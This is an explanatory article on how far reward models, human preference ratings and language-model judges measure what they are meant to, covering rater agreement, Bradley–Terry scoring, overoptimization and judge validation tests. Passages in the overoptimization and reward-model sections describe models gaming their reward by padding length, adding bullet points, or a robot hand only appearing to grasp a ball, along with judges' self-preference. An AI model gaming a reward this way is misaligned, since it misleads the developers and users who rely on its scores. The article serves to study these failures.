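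Most of this loss comes from the datasets, not the supervisors. On the other datasets, ordinary students were on average 6.37 points less accurate than a strong model trained on the test dataset's own correct labels. A strong model trained on correct labels from the student's dataset was 5.22 points behind, which leaves 1.15 points for the supervisor's errors. A model can learn one set of preferences more accurately without getting better at predicting another. For example, the large Qwen model trained on the correct HelpSteer3 labels scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the small Qwen supervisor scored 59.4%.

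The datasets differ in their questions, the style and length of their answers, and who judged them. For example, several people graded each HelpSteer3 comparison, whereas the UltraFeedback preferences come from GPT-4's ratings. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

Le and colleagues penalised changes to the student's internal activations during training, which reduced the part of the loss caused by the supervisors' errors from 1.15 to 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the activations close to their pretrained state, so this result fits the view that the student's advantage comes from pretraining. On Anthropic Helpful, the penalty raised the gain of the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 from 1.46 to 8.19 points, but the Qwen student trained on the same data did worse with the penalty and ended 2.61 points below its supervisor.

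The study also contains a recovered share of 1,537.5%, for the Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The supervisor scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling model 88.05%, so the calculation is

(89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The test set has 1,222 pairs of answers, so each pair accounts for about 0.08 percentage points of accuracy. The student got about 15 more pairs right than its supervisor, and the ceiling model got about one more than the supervisor. The recovered share divides the first gap by the second. If the ceiling model had got two fewer pairs right, the share would have been about −1,500%, even though the student's accuracy would have been the same. The standard deviation of accuracy between training runs was also 0.4 to 0.8 points for all three models, several times the gap between the ceiling model and the supervisor.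 When that gap is this small, the student's gain in percentage points is more informative than the recovered share.

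## Reward models trained on human preference ratings

Burns and colleagues treated people's preferences between chatbot answers as correct, but people can misjudge which answer is better. These errors matter because developers use such comparisons to train chatbots, in a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

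### From comparisons to scores

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. Three to five people independently judged each pair. They chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or rejected both answers as invalid, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. Over 6,400 people took part, and those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree.

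Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores a and b, it predicts

probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores predict 50%, and a lead of 1 for A predicts 73%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the loss that training minimises. For one comparison it is

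loss = log(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B.

If three in four raters prefer response A to response B, the best prediction is a 75% chance that a rater prefers A, which requires A's reward to exceed B's by log 3 ≈ 1.10. The minority votes reduce A's lead but do not reverse it. In practice, each pair gets only a few votes, so the model has to average over similar pairs.

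Whether a rating is correct depends on the construct it is meant to measure, which varies between projects. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked participants which answer they would prefer to receive. Wang and colleagues told their raters to check facts online and, for code, to consider whether it had enough comments. People rating their own preferences can err only through carelessness or a change of mind, but raters judging the quality of an answer can all be wrong together.

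### What agreement between raters implies

Suppose each rater picks the better answer 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two raters agree when both are right (0.75 × 0.75) or both are wrong (0.25 × 0.25), which happens 62.5% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time agrees with a rater 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. Even a perfect model would agree with a rater only 75% of the time.

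If a rater is right with probability p and the model with probability q, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, and it behaves like a correlation, so this is Spearman's attenuation formula in another form. It can also be used to calculate accuracy from agreement rates. If two raters agree 62.5% of the time, then (2p − 1)² = 0.25 and the raters' accuracy, p, is 75%. If the model agrees with a rater 70% of the time, the model's accuracy, q, must be 90%. A developer could therefore conclude that the model is more accurate than the raters without knowing any of the correct answers.

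This inference fails when raters share errors. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse answer sounds more convincing and raters choose it 75% of the time, while in the other 80% they choose the better answer 75% of the time. Two raters still agree on 62.5% of pairs, but each is now right only 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65% of the time. Now compare a *popularity model*, which has a 90% chance of picking the answer most raters would choose, with a *quality model*, which has a 90% chance of picking the better answer, however the answers sound.

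| | Agreement with a rater | Picks the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 62.5% | 65% |
| Popularity model | 70% | 74% |
| Quality model | 62% | 90% |

A developer who chose a model by its agreement with the raters would choose the popularity model. That model is still right more often than the raters, because most raters are right about most pairs. If the worse answer sounded more convincing in 60% of pairs, the raters would be right 45% of the time and the popularity model 42%, but their agreement figures would not change.

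### Published agreement figures

People do not always give the same preference twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. By the formula, someone who agrees with themselves 68% of the time makes their usual choice about 80% of the time.

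*DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human votes, excluding ties. A proprietary model agreed with the vote on 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 73.9% of coding pairs, while a public one agreed on 70.8% and 57.3%. A model can do no better than always pick the answer voters are most likely to choose, so the mathematics votes must have been at least 87.5% predictable, apart from sampling error. That leaves little room for random error in those votes. The public model's lower figures come mostly from its own mistakes.

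*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts compare each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The study trained one model to write a marking guide for each question, and a second model used the guide to score the reports. Its scores matched the experts' majority verdict on 65.7% of test pairs. The study calls 71.4% a practical upper bound for models trained on these labels and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

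This conclusion depends on why the experts disagree. If they are all equally accurate on every pair, each must be right 83% of the time, and a majority of three would be right 92% of the time. A perfect model would then match 92% of the labels and a fourth expert would match 78%, so the reward model falls well short of both.

The supposed limit of 71.4% on how often a model can match the labels holds only if the experts always agree on 43% of pairs and in effect choose at random on the rest. A model could then match all the labels in the first group and half of those in the second. Three votes per pair cannot distinguish this explanation from the alternative, because both predict unanimous verdicts on 57% of pairs, close to the 57.8% observed.

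In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with one another in almost 80% of cases, while agreement between humans and language models reached 90%. If the annotators' errors were independent, even a perfect model would agree with a typical annotator only 89% of the time. The human in the pair that reached 90% may have been more accurate than the other annotators, or may have shared some of the model's errors.

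Filtering can also inflate agreement between raters. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but only after keeping the three ratings of each pair that agreed best and dropping pairs on which these differed by more than 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found values of only 0.27 and 0.39 in two other datasets, one of them an earlier release in the HelpSteer series.

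Even random ratings would look reliable if the pairs with large disagreements were dropped. If three people chose among the six verdicts at random, dropping the pairs on which they differed by more than 2 points would leave 28% of the pairs, with a kappa of about 0.8. The share of pairs kept is therefore better evidence of reliability than the kappa for those pairs.

### Errors that raters share

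Raters can judge only what they can see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A confident tone could similarly mislead raters who cannot check a claim and have to judge it by how it sounds.

Gao and colleagues report that chatbots trained with reward models sometimes wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better. They describe two ways a reward model could come to overvalue length even if raters do not. Longer answers may be better within the range of the training data, and the model may wrongly extend the pattern to much longer ones. Or informative answers may tend to be long, so the model rewards length instead of information.

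The evidence on what sways raters depends on how researchers look for it. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' written reasons for their preferences. Only 5.9% of the justifications mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, such as similarity to the user's prompt. The paper takes this as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance worked, but it also cites earlier findings that such factors substantially influence human judgements. Written reasons include only influences that people notice and are willing to admit, so a rater who likes an answer because it agrees with them will probably write that it is correct.

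A more direct test would change one feature at a time, for example by giving raters a confident and a hesitant version of the same answer. If they preferred the confident version whether or not the answer was right, a reward model could learn that preference from their choices.

Conflicts between raters can also give a reward model a bias that none of the raters has. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of opposing preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format. If some raters want brevity and others want detail, their votes on length may cancel out, leaving the model to rely on whatever else predicts the choices.

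### Do some ratings express no preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings do not reflect a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people often gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form a preference only when asked, and may form a different one if the wording changes.

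Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave different scores to an identical answer, and judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 reflected a preference constructed on the spot. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7% of paired ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points.

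The researchers selected the 44 cases because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases do not show how common such differences are. Among all 683 PRISM pairs in which one person rated very similar material twice, the two ratings differed by that much in 20%. Scores can also vary more than choices do, because someone in a generous mood may rate every answer 20 points higher and still prefer the same one.

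*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests choices directly by repeating comparisons. Agreement of 68% after three days suggests that preferences are real but unstable, though with so few comparisons the true figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Slight preferences seem less stable than strong ones, as Ghafouri and colleagues would expect, but chance could explain that difference in a sample this small.

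A choice made without a preference adds random error to the training data. It moves the predicted probability towards 50% and wastes a label, but does not favour the worse answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue, however, that inconsistency skews ratings in one direction. The less consistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

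Random ratings could also produce this pattern. Raters who pick numbers at random will average about 50, so they lower the mean wherever careful raters score above 50. Comparisons avoid this problem if the two answers appear in random order.

Preferences that depend on wording are a greater threat to validity. One PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to an equivalent request. If a wording sways most raters the same way, averaging their ratings does not remove the error. Repeating the question would not reveal every problem of this kind. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

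### Training another model to raise the score

A reward model's errors matter more when developers use it to change a chatbot's answers. The simplest method is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as good answers.

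Gao and colleagues measured the effect without collecting new human ratings. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model. It labelled the answer it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, on these labels. They then used each proxy to select answers or train a model to produce them, and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

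They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original chatbot's. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4. The gold score followed these curves, where α and β depend on the proxy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

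reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.1, the first curve gives a gold score of d(1 − 0.1d). This rises to 2.5 at d = 5, falls to zero at d = 10 and is negative after that. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

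Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and its reliability is 0.8. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1.6 points above the mean on the gold model. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as extremely long ones.

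In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the standard of truth, so the results measure the loss of fidelity to that model under optimisation. They cannot show that a reward model has become more valid than its raters, because any departure from the gold model counts as an error. The gold model had itself learned from human ratings, so a proxy that avoided one of the gold model's biases would be scored as less accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out errors that arise because the labels differ from what people want.

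In one version of their experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which randomly contradicted the gold model that served as the truth. The highest gold score that a proxy could achieve still grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, as it did with perfect labels. This supports the view that random rating errors average out, although the formula fitted slightly less well with noisy labels.

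The same formula implies rapidly diminishing returns from adding comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that developers should allow more optimisation only as the amount of preference data grows. None of their experiments included errors that raters share.

Training a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature the training exploited.

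### Does an accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, or how often it ranks the preferred or correct answer highest. The quality of the answers it helps produce is a more independent criterion, especially on tasks with known solutions. Malik and colleagues measured both for 113 reward models, using each model to choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

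Benchmark accuracy was much less informative about the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced poor chatbots, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good ones. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the chatbot were built from different base models, even if the reward model had a high score.

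Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of the difference. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a chatbot's typical answers all score 0.50 or 0.51, the scores provide almost no training signal, even if their order is perfect.

Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different answers. It improved the chatbot more slowly than reward models that ranked only two thirds of pairs correctly. Across their small set of reward models, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the chatbot's early improvement, while accuracy on the chatbot's own answers correlated at −0.28. The constructed model helps to explain the negative correlation, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship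 varies with the choice of reward models. Inaccurate reward models also did more harm when training ran longer.

Two reward models with equal accuracy can also differ in what they reward. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and used each to train the same chatbot:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
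| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 with unsound reasons | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Chatbot trained with it | Improved | Deteriorated |

A reward model may correctly score one answer above another but for the wrong reason. For example, it may favor an answer for its bullet points when the answer is better because it is more sympathetic. A chatbot can then earn a high score from that reward model by adding bullet points.

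Two reward models are too few to establish the cause. The measure of soundness also has a weakness, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro itself, it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons on all three benchmarks, as one would expect when a model is compared with its own reasoning.

Other researchers have tried to improve the accuracy measure. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some ranking errors are harmless or helpful in reinforcement learning, and gives these errors less weight. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the trained chatbot's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on a benchmark testing preferences specific to individual users more closely match the results of both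 best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

### Getting more validity than the raters supply

The simplest way to improve on a single rater is to ask several. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. But pooling raters makes an error they share more consistent. On the pairs in the earlier example where the worse answer sounds more convincing, one rater is right 25% of the time, and a majority of three is right only 16% of the time.

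Developers can also discard the least reliable comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where people had rated one answer much better than the other. This reduces random error but leaves out close comparisons, so a good result on the remaining pairs is weak evidence that a reward model can tell two good answers apart.

Another approach adds information that the raters lacked. *Skywork-Reward-V2* notes that human annotators may not be experts in every kind of mathematics or coding problem, and combines human annotation with annotation by language models. Labels improved when the annotating model was given a description of what each preference was about.

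One of the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward models came first on RewardBench 2 with a score of 84.1%. Malik and colleagues built much of that benchmark from answers whose correctness they could check, for example with software that tests whether an answer follows an instruction. The result is therefore better evidence of validity than agreement with more raters would be.

Gao and colleagues consider collecting fresh ratings as the chatbot changes, so that the reward model learns about the new kinds of answer. If the chatbot moves the same total distance d in k equal rounds instead of one, and α and β stay the same in every round, their formula predicts that the final gold score is higher by β × d × log k. Fresh ratings could correct a reward model that had wrongly extended a preference for length, but not the raters' own preference for length.

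Lai and colleagues instead train the reward model on reasons as well as verdicts, rewarding it only if it picks the right answer and gives a reason that matches a reference reason. Compared with training on verdicts alone, this reduced the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons on HelpSteer3 from 46.9% to 29.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose only from 75.5% to 76.3% on HelpSteer3, but from 88.1% to 92.0% on RewardBench 2. Chatbots trained with the new reward models also improved more. Because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons, some of the added validity probably came from that model and not from the human ratings.

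## Language-model judges, and judges trained on their verdicts

A language-model judge receives instructions and one or two answers, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice of the better answer. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, developers use these verdicts to compare models, supply rewards for reinforcement learning and filter synthetic training data. A judge's errors can therefore affect new models as well as published comparisons.

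### Which instrument each judge imitates

A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. Nobody has trained it on ratings for the task, so it doesn't imitate an instrument the way an essay-scoring engine does. Researchers nevertheless treat it as a substitute for human raters and measure how closely it agrees with them.

Other models are trained specifically to judge. Some are trained on human verdicts and imitate the raters, as a reward model does, while a *distilled judge* imitates another judge. To build a distilled judge, developers collect questions and answers, ask a strong model such as GPT-4 for verdicts, and train a smaller model to reproduce them. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts, which cost about $4,000.

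It can be hard to find out which instrument a trained judge has copied, because published accounts disagree. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-3.5 as the source of the training labels for the judge PandaLM, while *JudgeBench* (2024) says that PandaLM learned from crowdsourced human preferences. For another judge, Auto-J, the first paper lists humans as the source of the labels, while *JudgeBench* says that it learned from public preference data with GPT-4 judgements added.

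### From agreement rates to a statistical test

Early studies validated prompted judges by measuring their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That result did much to popularize such judges, but it provided no rule for deciding when a judge was good enough for a new task.

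Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed such a rule. It needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside and treat the others as the standard.
2. On each item, compare how well the model's label and the absent annotator's label match the others' labels. For categories, the measure is the share of the others who chose the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
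3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the absent annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the model's labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
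5. Repeat this for every annotator, correct for the number of tests, and count the annotators the model "wins" against. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as an annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 85%. With ε set to 0.15, the model wins if the data rule out a deficit of 15 points or more. The model can therefore win even if it is slightly worse than the annotator, and it can lose because there were too few items to rule out a deficit that large.

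Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Almost all the models passed on four of them. None passed on MT-Bench, the collection of chatbot conversations from the 2023 study, or on SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, when the prompt contained only instructions. Two models passed on samples from SummEval when the prompt also included four examples with human scores.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that the judge with the best possible result is one that always gives the annotators' majority label for categories and their mean for numerical scores. The test therefore measures how closely a judge agrees with the annotators as a group, and a judge that corrected a mistake most of them had made would do worse.

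A recent example of a pass comes from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), which developed a method for describing what individual neurons in a language model respond to and used two Gemini models to judge the descriptions. Three graduate students labelled 50 cases for each judge, and ε was 0.15.

The first judge had to pick which of five descriptions explained a neuron's activity. On average, it did at least as well as the absent student in 89% of cases, while the student did at least as well as the judge in 81%. The judge won against two of the three students. The second judge, which compared two descriptions of the same neuron, won against all three, although its average lead was only 89.7% to 88.5%. With 50 cases, a lead that small is good evidence that the judge is not 15 points worse than a student, but not that it is better.

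### A test for changing groups of annotators

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all the items, which crowd workers seldom do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many resamples of the data. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if human agreement, corrected for chance, is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement must fall by less than 0.04.

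Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each model used whichever prompt worked best for it. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

The results depended mostly on the task. Every model passed at labelling sentiment in restaurant reviews. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90 and fell to 0.61 or lower when a model's labels were included. In 49 of the 71 passes, the model's labels raised agreement. A judge with less random error than a person would raise agreement, but so would one that shared the majority's biases.

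One dataset contains human labels for photographs of objects whose true category is on record, so accuracy could be checked independently of the annotations. The average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So on this task, fidelity to the annotators was a good guide to validity. But people make few mistakes in naming everyday objects, and they may share many more when they judge whether an essay is persuasive.

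### Are the human judgements valid?

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, object to validating language-model judges against human ratings. Agreement with another measure is evidence of convergent validity only if that measure is valid, and they doubt that human ratings of generated text are. They cite a review of twenty years of such ratings, which found that researchers often defined their criteria inconsistently or not at all, and gave annotators vague instructions.

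Their main example is SummEval. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5. For fluency, they had to consider whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Chehbouni and colleagues examined how three later studies asked language models to rate fluency on the same data:

- One wrote its own definition and used a scale from 1 to 3.
- One kept the original definition but called the lowest score "disfluency", which is a disorder of speech. It used scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 100.
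- One gave no definition, and asked for either a choice between two summaries or a score from 1 to 10.

All three models' scores may have correlated with the human ratings, but that would not show that the models and people were rating the same thing. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges confuse fluency with relevance, which is a failure of discriminant validity. Good summaries tend to be both fluent and relevant, so the scores of a judge that confuses the two can still correlate well with human ratings of either.

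Later work addresses part of this criticism. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, so that the annotators share some signal for a model to preserve. In their simulations, a model that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when it was lower. This rule excludes ratings that are mostly noise, but not errors that the annotators share.

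Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, accepts that high agreement does not prove that judges and people rate the same construct. People therefore rate a random sample of the answers, and Kim uses the judge's scores only to help predict the ratings people would have given the rest. The estimate remains valid even if the judge measures something else, although a judge that predicts human ratings badly will not save much work. Kim assumes, however, that the human ratings are a gold standard for a well-defined construct, and if they are not, the method will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

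Neither reply validates the human ratings themselves. Validating them requires an outside criterion, such as the recorded categories of the photographs or the professional error annotations that researchers used to check translation ratings.

### Distilled judges compared with their teachers

For a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, GPT-4 is the instrument, and human verdicts can serve as the outside criterion for both. Huang and colleagues compared four trained judges with their teachers on this basis, each judge having 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with the trained judge first and its teacher second. The first test uses human verdicts that PandaLM's developers collected on material similar to PandaLM's training data. MT-Bench has longer conversations than any the four judges had trained on, and in SALAD-Bench the judge picks the safer of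 two answers.

| Judge | Teacher | Human verdicts | MT-Bench | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | GPT-3.5 | 69.0 vs 64.4 (exceeded) | 55.2 vs – | 57.0 vs 95.5 (fell short) |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 68.2 vs 75.8 (fell short) | 48.7 vs 66.9 (fell short) | 82.5 vs 98.8 (fell short) |
| Auto-J | GPT-4, humans or both | 72.2 vs 75.8 (fell short) | 51.7 vs 66.9 (fell short) | 86.9 vs 98.8 (fell short) |
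| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 45.3 vs 75.8 (fell short) | 53.2 vs 66.9 (fell short) | – |

PandaLM is the only one of these judges that beat its teacher, GPT-3.5, and it did so on familiar material. Random error in GPT-3.5's verdicts could explain this. But GPT-3.5 did better with more careful prompting, scoring 70.0 when it had to reason before answering and 70.7 when the prompt contained examples. PandaLM roughly matched those scores. Models that Huang and colleagues trained for the same test did a little better than PandaLM, at 70.9 to 72.4.

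The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges trained on GPT-4's verdicts. Huang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which is newer than the one that labelled JudgeLM's data. Some of the gap between JudgeLM and GPT-4 may therefore reflect improvements in GPT-4.

On tests labelled by GPT-4, the same judges looked much better. JudgeLM agreed with 82.4% of the labels in its own test set, and the newer GPT-4 agreed with 84.2%. Prometheus's scores correlated at 0.86 with the GPT-4 scores in its test set, compared with 0.74 for the newer GPT-4. These figures measure how closely a judge matches one version of GPT-4. Prometheus did far worse than GPT-4 at matching human verdicts, but a developer who saw only these figures could conclude that it was as good a judge.

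Part of Prometheus's problem was that it had learned to score one answer at a time, so Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately and then compared the scores. According to *JudgeBench*, its successor, Prometheus 2, merges the weights of a model trained on single scores with those of a model trained on comparisons.

The trained judges also made mistakes that their teachers mostly avoided. Huang and colleagues tested them on pairs in which the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The four judges chose the better answer in only 17% to 47% of these pairs, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4 and 50% for random guessing. In ordinary training data, the better answer is often also more polished, so a model can reproduce most of GPT-4's verdicts by choosing the more polished answer.

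Another result from Huang and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a simple text classifier, which cannot follow instructions or write explanations, to predict GPT-4's verdicts. It matched 81.3% of the labels in JudgeLM's test set, about one percentage point less than JudgeLM. Evidently, a model can closely match GPT-4's verdicts on familiar material with little of what makes GPT-4 a good judge.

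These judges are old, but developers still train their own. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write that trained judges are often preferable to prompted frontier models because they perform better at smaller sizes and resist common biases better. They also argue that standard evaluations don't measure how long a judge stays useful. A judge trained on the answers of today's models will have to grade answers from later models, and answers to questions it has never seen.

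### Judges and the models related to them

A judge can share errors with the models it evaluates. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) lists self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, among the biases that can distort comparisons between models. A judge from the same family as the model under test may also miss that model's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

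The problem is harder to detect when models also supply the labels used to check the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 items in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated to those experts labelled the other 39. The reported agreement is therefore mostly between models, as the paper acknowledges.

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found evidence that even models from different developers share errors. They studied grammar tests made of *minimal pairs*, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, with only one meant to be acceptable. A language model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Test developers normally ask native speakers to confirm which sentence is acceptable. Tang and Qu asked Gemini, Claude and GPT models to do this and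 compared them with people.

The purpose of the check is to find bad items, and on the English test the judges missed most of them. In 19 of the 348 pairs, at most half of the people had chosen the sentence that was meant to be acceptable. The judges found 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single person found 47%. When the judges had to choose the better sentence, they agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of all pairs, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. A judge that approved every item would also agree with the majority about 95% of the time, but it would find none of the bad items.

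The judges' false alarms were also systematic. Tang and Qu tested ten open models, most of them from different developers than the judges, on English and French pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those the main judge had flagged as bad. Removing every flagged pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number at random.

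Some of these pairs may simply be difficult. The models were also 13.7 points less accurate on supported pairs that a single person had flagged. But the gap was larger for all six ways of using the three judges, and for a panel of the three. A replication in Dutch, with the methods fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, so in this case the shared errors mainly made the models look better than they were.

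### How unequal errors reverse a comparison

Rankings can change if a judge is more lenient towards one system. Suppose system A is right 60% of the time and system B 55%. The judge passes 90% of the right answers from both, but it passes 10% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because B is related to the judge and makes some of the same mistakes. The judge then passes 58% of A's answers and 63% of B's, which ranks B above A.

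| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that pass | 60% × 90% = 54% | 55% × 90% = 49.5% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40% × 10% = 4% | 45% × 30% = 13.5% |
| Accuracy the judge reports | 58% | 63% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 55% |

The judge puts B five points ahead of A when B is five points behind. Yet its verdicts are correct for 90% of A's answers and 81% of B's, so researchers who pooled the two in a validation study would find about 85% accuracy and might well approve the judge.

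The judge's errors would do less damage if it made them at the same rate for both systems. If it passed 20% of the wrong answers from each, it would report 62% for A and 58.5% for B, which is the right order but too small a gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds comparisons between models more fragile than estimates for a single model, because a correction that works for one model may not work equally well for another.

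### Correcting the verdicts

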